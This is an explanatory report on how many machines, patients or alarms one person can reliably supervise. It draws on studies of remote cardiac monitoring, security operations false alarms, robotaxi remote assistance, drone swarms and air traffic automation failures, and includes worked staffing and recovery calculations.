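In *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested 12 working technicians with 36 traces each. 52% of responses were correct. The technicians scored 0.48 on the standard sensitivity scale, where 0 means guessing. Someone with that score and no bias towards either answer would be right about 59% of the time if half the events were signals.

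Technicians recognised urgent alerts in 9 seconds and the two middle levels in 35 and 39 seconds. These alerts all came with a sound. The lowest level, which appeared only on the screen, took 13 minutes. Someone who looked at each of the 36 traces in turn for two seconds would see them all in 72 seconds and find a new problem after 36 seconds on average. The technicians recognised urgent alerts much faster than that and silent ones much more slowly, so they were probably relying on the alarms to know where to look. If so, the number of patients a technician can watch depends heavily on how good the alarms are.

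Performance didn't decline significantly during the hour, but with 12 people and so many errors from the start, a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

Noticing a problem helps only if someone responds in time. Sandau and Funk describe a 78-year-old patient whose heart was slowing. The technician saw this and phoned the ward several minutes before staff found the patient, but the nurse was busy and the technician was put on hold. The patient's heart stopped while the technician waited. Nobody answered a second call, and the technician wondered whether staff were already with the patient or the reading was wrong. The patient died. Giving the technician fewer patients to watch wouldn't have helped, because the delay was on the ward.

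Staff can be slow to respond even when they are nearby. *In hospital cardiac arrest* describes 18 mock arrests on monitored hospital units. Staff took an average of 76 seconds to respond to the abnormal rhythm, though the times varied greatly, while an automatic defibrillator took about 8 seconds.

### Why most alarms are false

Software that is right 99% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack, and the software catches 99% of attacks but also raises an alarm for 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, which produce 99 alarms. The other 99,900 events produce 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real.

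The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 1999, according to Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack*. The next table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The software catches every attack | 9.1% |
| It flags 0.1% of harmless events instead of 1% | 50% |
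| One event in 10,000 is an attack | 1% |

Detecting more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real, because harmless events cause nearly all the alarms. Reducing how often harmless events trigger alarms raises that share much more. The share also determines how much work analysts in a security operations center (SOC) must do to find an attack. If triage takes five minutes per alarm and 9% of alarms are real, analysts spend about 55 minutes for each real one. If 50% are real, they spend ten minutes.

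The person checking the alarms will miss some real ones too. If analysts missed 16% of them, as Wolfe's participants did when one picture in ten had a target, the software and the analysts together would catch 83 of the 100 attacks, not the 99 that the software flags. Judging an alert is quite different from searching a picture, so the figure could be much better or worse. But a detection rate measured on the software alone will be higher than the whole system's rate.

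### What false alarms do to analysts

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023), two groups of people judged simulated security alarms. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were. The share of real alarms that people recognised (sensitivity) did not differ significantly between the groups. But when the group with more false alarms called an alarm real, they were right less often (their precision was 47% lower), and they took 40% longer.

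The rarity of real alarms could explain the entire drop in precision, even if false alarms did not damage people's judgement. Suppose an analyst recognises 90% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones. When half of all alarms are false, 82% of the alarms the analyst calls real are real. When 86% are false, that share falls to 42%. This is a relative drop in precision of 48%, with no change in the analyst's ability to tell real alarms from false ones.

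The extra time is therefore the more interesting result. If an alert takes seven minutes instead of five, an analyst with 288 minutes for alerts completes 41 in a shift instead of 57. Alerts may have taken longer because people became less sure of themselves, or because false alarms take longer to rule out than real ones take to confirm. Either way, a SOC that measures time per alert during a period with few false alarms could set its ratio of alerts to analysts too high for periods with more.

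*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. This is based partly on Roden's personal experience, but it is consistent with the value of local knowledge in triage.

Sawyer and colleagues found that people detected fewer signals when signals were rare. Layman and Roden's experiment may seem to contradict this because it used a different task. Sawyer's participants had to notice signals in a stream of events, whereas Layman and Roden's were shown each alarm and had to give an answer. In addition, 14% of the alarms in Layman and Roden's second group were real, so real alarms were not rare. Analysts in real SOCs face both problems, because they must decide which alerts to open and then judge them.

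Sawyer and colleagues warn that attackers might exploit this by using deception to "hack the human rather than the machine". For instance, an attacker could set off hundreds of harmless alerts before the real attack, so that alerts come faster and real threats are rarer among them.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff learn about false alarms by hearing them. PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, cites a study in which each intensive care bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes. Experts found that 88.8% of the abnormal heart rhythm alarms they checked were false, close to the share in Layman and Roden's second group.

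Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness caused by hearing too many alarms that are false or need no action. Sandau and Funk write that it has led to missed events and preventable deaths. Alarms that need no action resemble the benign triggers that security analysts complain about, because the reading is correct but doesn't matter for that patient.

Ignoring some alarms can be reasonable. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues found that most people in their experiment responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. For a nurse with several patients, every trip to a false alarm takes time from the other patients. But a nurse who ignores some alarms will sometimes miss a real emergency, even if the policy works well over hundreds of alarms.

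Nurses seem to distinguish urgent alarms from others. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. Responses became slightly slower with each hour of the shift, and nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Desensitisation could explain both patterns, but the slowdown could also be ordinary tiredness, and experienced nurses may be better at knowing which alarms can wait.

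Layman and Roden's participants still recognised real alarms when most were false, but they had to answer every alarm and had no other work to do. The experiment could therefore show how false alarms affect people's judgement of an alarm, but not whether they lead people to ignore alarms or respond late. Concerns about alarm fatigue are usually about this delay, as when a nurse leaves an alarm ringing while helping another patient.

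Hospitals can assign a technician, called a monitor watcher, to screen alarms before they reach the nurse. Sandau and Funk cite an observational study suggesting that this can reduce nurses' exposure to alarms. The technician must still check the false alarms, and has fewer other duties than a nurse but can't see the patient. Better alarm settings reduce the number of false alarms that anyone has to check, although stricter settings may miss some real events.

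### Too little work

If people miss signals during long quiet watches, giving them fewer items to supervise might make them miss more. Evidence from air traffic control seems to support this. In 1990, Paul Stager and Donald Hameluck reviewed reports of errors by Canadian controllers and found that most happened when workload was low or moderate. The collision at Überlingen also happened in light traffic.

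But controllers spend most of their time in light or moderate traffic, so most errors would happen then even if heavy traffic were far more dangerous. Suppose that moderate traffic accounts for 80% of working hours and 60% of errors, and heavy traffic for 5% of hours and 15% of errors. Moderate traffic would produce four times as many errors in total, even though an hour of heavy traffic is four times as likely to contain one. To learn whether quiet periods are dangerous, researchers need the number of hours worked at each level of traffic as well as the number of errors.

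Traffic that is light for a sector can still keep one person busy, as it did the controller working alone at the time of the Überlingen collision. The controller lacked help when the work picked up, which is a different problem from having too little to do.

In the FAA simulation described earlier, which kept adding aircraft until controllers gave up, no aircraft came too close to each other when complexity was low. This is evidence against the idea that light traffic is dangerous in itself. But every run became steadily busier, so no controller sat through hours of quiet. The controllers also knew more traffic was coming.

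So the case for a minimum amount of work is weaker than the case for a maximum. There is better evidence that watching is tiring even when little happens. In Sanghavi and colleagues' test, technicians' ratings of their workload rose from 38 out of 100 before the session to 64 after it, mostly because of mental effort and time pressure. A manager who assigns more patients to a technician who looks idle may be adding to an already demanding job. Shorter watches or a change of task are safer ways to deal with boredom.

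A drawback of lowering the ratio is that each technician sees fewer emergencies, and so has less practice with them and less reason to expect one. A technician with 16 patients will see a third as many as one with 48. At the Cleveland Clinic, there were about two and a half emergencies a day with a recent change in heart rhythm or rate across the whole operation, so any one technician would see few of them. Segall's trial couldn't measure this effect, because its simulated arrest came within a four-hour session regardless of the number of patients.

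Airport screeners also rarely find real weapons, so airports insert fake ones into the X-ray images to give screeners more to find. Hospitals can do something similar with simulated heart rhythms. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) tried this on working hospital units and found that nurses responded more slowly when they felt busier, while experience made no difference. A hospital that ran such tests regularly could measure response times at its own ratio of patients to staff, though the tests would have to be rare enough not to become another source of false alarms.

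## Supervising vehicles and drones that run themselves

Published ratios for people who supervise self-driving vehicles and drones range from about three machines per person to about a hundred. Most of the difference comes from what the person has to do. Some people watch their machines continuously and have to notice when one needs help. Others only answer requests, often from a different machine each time. They can supervise more machines because they spend time only on those that send requests.

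*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how driverless trucks from Aurora, an American company, request help from people. A truck may ask for advice about something like an unusual road closure, but the person who answers can't steer or brake. If nobody answers, the truck should make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

This is management by exception, and it has the same weakness here as in security work. A car that misreads the road without detecting the error sends no request for help.

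### Watching several cars at once

Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles one person can supervise ranged from 2 to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports an experiment at Coventry University, attributes much of this disagreement to studies that combined watching with intervening. If interventions take ten seconds in one study and two minutes in another, the studies will find different limits even if people watch equally well in both.

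The experiment therefore tested only monitoring. The 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. When a car seemed to need help, the participant passed it to a separate remote operator and went back to watching.

Participants had the best situation awareness when supervising five cars, and monitored best with five to seven. They could temporarily handle nine without a significant drop in performance. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, misjudging what they saw and handing over cars that didn't need help.

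The result for three cars is some evidence that too little work can cause errors. It is more direct evidence than the air traffic error reports because the researchers set the number of vehicles. But the errors were unnecessary interventions, which waste the operator's time and interrupt the car. A company mainly worried about missed emergencies might accept more of these errors.

The experiment had 24 participants, so a moderate decline at nine cars could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. Nobody watched more than nine, so the experiment can't show where performance collapses. The best number of cars per person probably also depends on how often the simulated cars got into difficulty. If real cars need help very rarely, the job becomes more like the vigilance experiments, in which people miss more signals when signals are rare. Innovate UK, a public agency, funded the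 experiment through a local project on automated vehicles. The researchers disclosed this as a possible competing interest and said the agency had no part in the work.

Dividing the work in this way also requires staff for both jobs. Suppose each car needs two minutes of help an hour and an operator can be busy 70% of the time. One operator can then help 21 cars. A fleet of 42 cars needs two operators, plus seven watchers with six cars each. The nine staff, most of them watchers, therefore supervise fewer than five cars per person.

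The number of vehicles can also change during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. A difference of two or four drones from the previous clip hardly affected accuracy. But after an increase of eight or twelve, people did worse than when they had already been watching the larger number.

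These are averages from small groups, without significance tests, and spotting a vanished drone is much simpler than judging traffic. The Coventry result is compatible with this one, because a surge from five cars to nine adds only four. Both results suggest that managers who must give someone more vehicles should add a few at a time.

### Waymo's 43 cars per agent

The robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Waymo published the numbers on the day it replied to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff.

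Waymo's agents work as a pool, so none has 43 particular cars to look after. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, when a car sends a question, software assigns it to a free agent with the right training, who answers and returns to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is clean, and others are about how to get round an obstacle. The car stays in control and settles most questions itself before an answer arrives. A senior team, included in the 70, deals with collisions, police and towing.

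Sharing requests among many agents makes a high ratio easier to sustain. In the simple queueing model, 80% of requests wait when one person works alone at 80% utilisation. When 70 people share one queue at the same utilisation, only about 5% wait, provided that requests arrive independently and anyone can take any of them. Waymo's pool is less flexible because its agents can take only the types of request they are certified to handle.

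The figure of 43 also includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair. Together, Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 miles an hour on the road, including stops, about 1,600 were driving at once, or 23 per agent. At an average of 20 miles an hour, it would be 17 per agent. If each person could watch six cars continuously, Waymo would need about 270 people on duty to watch 1,600 cars, instead of 70.

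By Waymo's figures, its agents could have given each ride at most 1 minute 46 seconds of help on average. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, spread over 400,000 rides. The actual average must have been lower, because agents who answer within seconds must be idle some of the time.

To tell whether 43 is close to a human limit, we would need to know how often cars ask for help, how long agents take and how busy they are. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo told Markey this information was a trade secret, but said requests per mile had fallen as its software improved.

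The kind of help vehicles need can also change quickly. At Motional, another of the seven companies, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. A ratio that suits one version of the software may therefore be wrong for the next.

Waymo's fleet has grown since February, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts it at around 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. Dividing that by February's 70 agents gives roughly 60 cars per agent, but this is not an actual staffing ratio, because Waymo expects to change its staffing as demand for help changes.

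A high ratio also doesn't show that agents give the right answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice. An agent who joins for a few seconds has to judge a scene without having seen what led up to it, much like someone who takes over a vehicle after losing track of the traffic.

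Companies also set different work schedules for the people who supervise their vehicles. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility, another self-driving company, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. A person may be able to supervise a given number of vehicles on one of these schedules but not on the other.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo tracks requests for help by city and time of day to keep enough agents on duty. This works for ordinary variation in demand, because cars in different places seldom need help for the same reason at the same time.

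On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent before proceeding. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers on streets that were already congested, which made the congestion worse.

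An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 500 cars share 70 agents. An agent takes one minute to answer a request, and the car stands still until it gets the answer. On a normal day, each car drives for half an hour between requests. About 16 agents are busy at any time, and hardly any car has to wait for an agent to become free.

Now suppose that dark traffic lights make each car request help after every two minutes of driving. The agents can answer at most 70 requests a minute, which is enough to keep only 140 cars moving. The other 360 are stopped, 70 of them being helped by an agent and 290 waiting in a queue that takes about four minutes. There are still only about seven cars per agent, but nearly three quarters of the fleet is stuck.

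Waymo's cars don't always need an answer before moving, so the real queue would have behaved differently. But the example shows why a company can't judge its ratio by how idle its agents are on a normal day. The delay itself can also do harm, since a waiting car may be blocking a junction that a fire engine needs to cross.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution during early deployment, and would now give cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue but removes a human check in conditions that are unusual for the car. The alternative is to employ enough agents to handle a rare emergency, but most of them would have little to do on other days.

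Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and, when necessary, calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars, like holding aircraft on the ground, works best before the workload surges.

Like the power cut, traffic jams on 4 July 2026 drew public scrutiny, and later that month San Francisco's mayor backed a bill in Congress to regulate self-driving cars, especially around emergency crews, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

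### Watching drones one by one

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology have studied how many aircraft one remote supervisor can monitor. According to Aerospace America, they first flew five drones at once, with one supervisor for each. They then ran simulations in which each supervisor monitored several.

The researchers also showed operators still mock-ups of a control screen showing ten aircraft. Operators worried that monitoring ten would leave them with much less attention for the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new screen design. Operators also said they would have to leave routine work to automation so they could deal with emergencies.

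A consultant who attended the presentation took four aircraft as a practical limit. The reported evidence does not firmly support that limit, because it consists of operators' opinions, with no measured drop in performance at five or six aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said that the number depends on the operator's tasks and that no single answer will fit every kind of drone.

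### One commander and a hundred robots

The highest ratio comes from trials in which the supervisor gave orders to groups of robots. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET, in which teams sent large numbers of small drones and ground robots into mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

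Their commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software could pick suitable vehicles, which then planned their own routes. On one day, the opening plan used eight tactics to send out 91 real vehicles, and 74 of them set off in the first 35 minutes. Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could drive that many vehicles individually, and compared the commander to a quarterback choosing a play.

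If each group counts as one machine, the commander's fan-out was about eight, which is close to the numbers from studies of single vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds during the final trials in November 2021, from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Commanders reached that score in 8 of the 12 shifts with data, but in only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%. The table shows seven of the shifts, with the number of vehicles planned for each.

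| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles | Estimates showing overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11th, 1 p.m. | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11th, 4:30 p.m. | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. (official visitors) | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 31 real | 0% |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m. (two commanders, one measured) | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

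Overload did not depend only on the number of vehicles. The shift with the highest share of overload had only 26 simulated vehicles. The next shift had the same number and no overload, but the other commander was in charge. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, during a network failure when the commander was struggling to get the system to accept orders.

One commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to select vehicles automatically because it had been mixing real drones with simulated ones. The commander had to choose each vehicle by hand to avoid launching a real drone near the safety crew. In that situation, a commander must handle vehicles one at a time but still has dozens of them. An organisation that decides how many vehicles each person supervises based on the easy 97% of the time will have too few people when the automation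 can't be trusted.

The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the visual part of the score came from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress also raises heart rate, which may have inflated the scores on the day of the official visit. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system, so a newly trained soldier might find the job harder. The trials didn't vary the number of robots while keeping the mission the same, so they can't show how many robots a commander can supervise before performance starts to fall.

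The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the system that passed orders to the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, whose team divided the human work into five roles. The commander set the mission, a separate operator gave the swarm its orders, and others looked after the vehicles' condition and the work in the field. "One person for a hundred robots" therefore describes only the command job, and the whole operation needed far more people.

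### Legal ratios for robotaxis and drones

According to an industry newsletter reproduced by Human Progress, China long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis on the road, out of concern for traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported 20 cars per remote operator in early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year.

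Waymo and Pony.ai would be about level if Pony.ai counts only cars on the road, because the comparable Waymo figure is then roughly 17 to 23 cars per operator. The newsletter instead uses Waymo's figure of 43 and concludes that Waymo is clearly ahead. The comparison also depends on whether Pony.ai's operators watch their cars or only answer requests.

Markey's office points out that the United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is working on legislation. A limit on the number of cars per agent would be easy to check, but in the power-cut example one agent could easily handle seven cars one day but far fewer the next. A limit on how long a car may wait for an answer would match the risk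 more closely. To enforce it, regulators would need the records of requests that companies now keep secret.

The FAA's basic rule for small commercial drones allows a pilot to fly only one at a time. Operators can apply for a waiver that lets one pilot run a light show with hundreds of drones. Those drones follow programmed paths, and the pilot mostly decides whether to start the show and when to stop it.

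## Taking over when automation fails

One pilot can supervise hundreds of drones in a light show partly because the pilot can stop the show if something goes wrong. Air traffic can't be stopped in mid-air, so if software lets one controller handle twice as many aircraft and then fails, someone still has to keep all those aircraft apart.

In most experiments, automation lets one person handle more aircraft or machines in normal conditions, but it also tends to make that person worse at taking over. A ratio of aircraft or machines to people that works well while the software runs may therefore be too high when it fails.

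### Out of the loop

People who take over a task after supervising automation are often slower or less accurate than people who were doing it themselves all along. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is that people lose skills they no longer practise, but the problem can also appear within a single session, before those skills have had time to fade.

Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions. They compared five levels of control:

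- the person decided and acted without help;
- the system made suggestions, and the person decided;
- the system decided, but acted only if the person agreed;
- the system acted unless the person vetoed the action;
- the system did everything.

The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Under automation, people still took in the basic facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from working out the situation themselves to passively receiving information about it.

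In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment with a different task, Endsley and David Kaber found that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well.

Air traffic tasks show a similar pattern. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control a simulated sector that usually held about eight aircraft. For half the students, software resolved conflicts by itself, telling one aircraft to climb 1,000 feet. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. Both versions missed the same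 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting software resolved those conflicts faster.

They also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. This matters for ratios because a failure that adds work also makes the person less able to cope with it. The students knew from experience that the software was unreliable, since it missed one conflict in five. Controllers using software that almost never fails would have less reason to look for misses and would probably do worse.

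### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

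For some people the routine always caught the same share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Some of them had a routine that always caught a low share, so people can apparently come to rely on bad automation as well as good, as long as it performs consistently.

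The effect disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor, and they caught malfunctions very efficiently however the routine behaved. Complacency therefore differs from the vigilance decrement, which can appear when watching is the only task. Complacency seems to be partly a decision about where to direct attention, and often a reasonable one, because checking a routine that usually works takes time away from tasks that need doing. But a company that gives someone more machines because each now needs less attention creates the conditions in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

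More reliable software doesn't remove complacency. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, points out that as automation improves, failures become rarer and a person is more likely to miss one when it happens. People can still miss fewer failures in total, as with email filters that remove most attacks. That gain disappears if managers use the better software to justify so much more traffic that each missed failure becomes much harder to recover from.

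Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), tested experienced controllers with software that warned of conflicts. The test simulated "free flight", in which pilots choose more of their own routes and traffic is harder to predict. When the software was reliable, controllers detected conflicts better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected one particular conflict better without it. This result rests on very few conflicts, but it is important because the controllers were working professionals and the software did help them when it was reliable.

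### Two and three times normal traffic

In 2007, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California tested how many aircraft one person could keep apart with software that resolved conflicts. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) gives the most detailed account. Nine people, four of them recently retired controllers, each worked two combined sectors in half-hour runs. The sectors held about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft at a time, which was one, two or three times normal traffic.

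In half of the runs, participants planned every change of route or height themselves, using a tool that let them test a change before sending it. In the other half, they could also ask the software for a solution. Homola then ran the software alone, with nobody resolving conflicts. A separation violation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance.

| | 30 aircraft | 60 aircraft | 90 aircraft |
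|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per run, person alone | 0.06 | 1.81 | 28.19 |
| Violations per run, person with software | 0.06 | 0.56 | 4.13 |
| Violations per run, software alone | 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| Average workload (1 to 7), person alone | 1.05 | 2.57 | 5.12 |
| Average workload (1 to 7), person with software | 1.01 | 2.06 | 2.88 |

The software helped, especially in the heaviest traffic. Without it, people working with 90 aircraft had nearly one violation a minute, and participants gave up partway through four runs. With it, they still had about four violations in half an hour, which no real control centre would accept. Homola and colleagues write in a conference paper on the same experiment that triple traffic would not pass the "spill your coffee" test, presumably meaning that a controller could not safely be distracted even briefly.

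These runs were also easier than real air traffic control. In every run, separate software detected all the conflicts, and participants knew they could trust it. Their only job was to resolve the conflicts, so one person could manage 30 aircraft in two sectors with almost no effort.

The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the software misses a conflict. It does suggest what would happen if the software stopped resolving conflicts but kept detecting them. Violations would rise from about one every two runs to nearly two per run with 60 aircraft, and about sevenfold with 90. A sudden stop might be worse, because people in the unaided runs had handled the traffic themselves from the start. In the first few minutes it might be better, because the software would already have resolved the nearest conflicts.

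The workload ratings don't reveal this. A controller handling 60 aircraft with the software rated the work at about 2 out of 7, so a manager looking only at that rating would conclude that the controller could handle more.

Later NASA simulations gave the software more of the work. *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010) summarises a 2008 simulation with two and three times normal traffic. The software resolved 98% of the conflicts it detected well in advance. But controllers and a backup system resolved only 75% of the conflicts in which aircraft were close to losing separation, some of which the researchers had scripted.

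In the 2010 simulation, with 1.5 and two times normal traffic, software detected and resolved conflicts and passed difficult cases to the controller. If it found a conflict less than three minutes ahead, a backup worked out an emergency turn and sent it to the aircraft when two minutes were left. The controller then had to get the aircraft back on course. More than 99% of conflicts ended safely, but some aircraft still came too close. Prevot (2011) reports that these violations came from conflicts that arose at short notice, particularly among climbing and descending aircraft in complex traffic. Workload was manageable in most situations, though controllers found the operation less acceptable as traffic rose.

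Even automation that resolves 99% of conflicts would leave a good deal for people to catch. The double-traffic runs of 2007 had about 42 conflicts in half an hour, so a 1% failure rate would leave one unresolved roughly every 70 minutes.

### Fifteen aircraft too many

Suppose a controller can handle 15 aircraft by hand and 30 with software that resolves conflicts. Each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector, so with 30 inside, 2.5 enter and 2.5 leave every minute. If the software stops, 15 aircraft have to leave before the controller can handle the rest by hand.

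If no more aircraft enter, the number falls by 2.5 a minute and reaches 15 after six minutes. If traffic managers instead cut arrivals to 1.25 a minute, the rate the controller can sustain by hand, it takes 12 minutes to reach 15. Each minute of delay in restricting arrivals adds a minute to either time.

Doubling the traffic also more than doubles the work, because it brings about four times as many conflicts. With Welch and colleagues' values for a typical sector, 15 aircraft take about 72% of the sector team's time, and 30 would need about 200%. The team would also have to call neighbouring sectors to stop the arrivals, which would add to that work.

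In Homola's fully automated runs, the software resolved conflicts up to eight minutes ahead. If it stopped, aircraft that followed their instructions should have had clear paths for about eight minutes, which gives the controller some time to take over. Stopping all arrivals within two minutes would be just enough, since the sector would then fall to 15 aircraft at the eight-minute mark. Halving arrivals would reduce the number of aircraft too slowly.

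### Making recovery easier

Designers can display what the software is doing, so the controller has less to work out after a failure. The National Research Council considers such displays necessary but not sufficient, because people remember a situation better when they have made some of the choices themselves. Endsley and Kiris's experiment supports this, because people had the facts but still understood them less well. Griffiths and colleagues' highlighting software left the decision to the person, which may be why it led to quicker recovery.

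When one controller supervises many aircraft, the display also can't show as much about each one. NASA's 2010 screen showed nearly 50 aircraft in one sector and hid most of each aircraft's label until the controller asked for it. With the full labels used today, controllers would have spent most or all of their time moving overlapping labels apart. A controller taking over from the software on that screen would have to open labels one by one or work with overlapping labels.

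A system can also be built to lose its functions in stages. In the 2007 experiment, people who still had conflict detection averaged about two violations in half an hour with double traffic, which isn't safe but is far better than having to find the conflicts as well. An abrupt failure leaves people less time to respond, but they know about it, whereas they may not notice a gradual loss of accuracy. The National Research Council describes a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed without an obvious warning. The ship drifted off course and ran aground near Nantucket, and the crew had not checked other sources of position that would have revealed the error.

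Regularly doing the task by hand helps operators maintain both their skill and their attention. The report on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot returned control to the crew, listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, industry guidance now recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand.

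Practice can also help within a shift. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes and then returned it to the automation. Afterwards they were about 66% better at detecting the automation's failures, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. Controllers who did the same would handle fewer aircraft on average. A controller who handled 15 aircraft by hand for ten minutes, then 30 with automation for 20 minutes, would average 25.

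Managers could reduce this drawback by scheduling the practice for quiet periods. Brian Hilburn tried something similar in 1996 with experienced controllers and simulated traffic near Amsterdam. Controllers who had software advice in heavy traffic and worked by hand in light traffic had a lower workload than those whose level of help never changed, and they also tended to monitor better. But practice in light traffic may not prepare someone to take over 30 aircraft, and other experiments found that performance can suffer when automation switches on and off too often.

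Measurements of a controller's condition might help decide when to switch. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 20 professional controllers as they handled more than 15 aircraft. Each worked for eight minutes with advanced tools, eight without them, and eight with tools that malfunctioned, for example by marking a conflict as handled when it wasn't. A score from these recordings correlated with performance, but the performance measure is questionable. It divides an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, so controllers who rate themselves lower score higher. It is too early to use such a score to set traffic levels.

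### Limits set by recovery

The remaining option is to limit traffic to what people can recover from. The National Research Council's model compares the time a team needs to recover with the time it has. Automation can increase the time needed, because people who haven't been actively controlling the traffic may take longer to recover. It can also allow denser traffic, which leaves them less time and fewer safe ways to turn an aircraft.

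The worked example can be turned into such a limit. The controller has eight minutes, less the delay before arrivals stop, to get down to 15 aircraft:

highest safe number = manual limit ÷ (1 − time left ÷ crossing time)

| Delay before arrivals stop | Most aircraft with the software |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 30 |
| 3 minutes | 25 |
| 5 minutes | 20 |
| 8 minutes | 15 |

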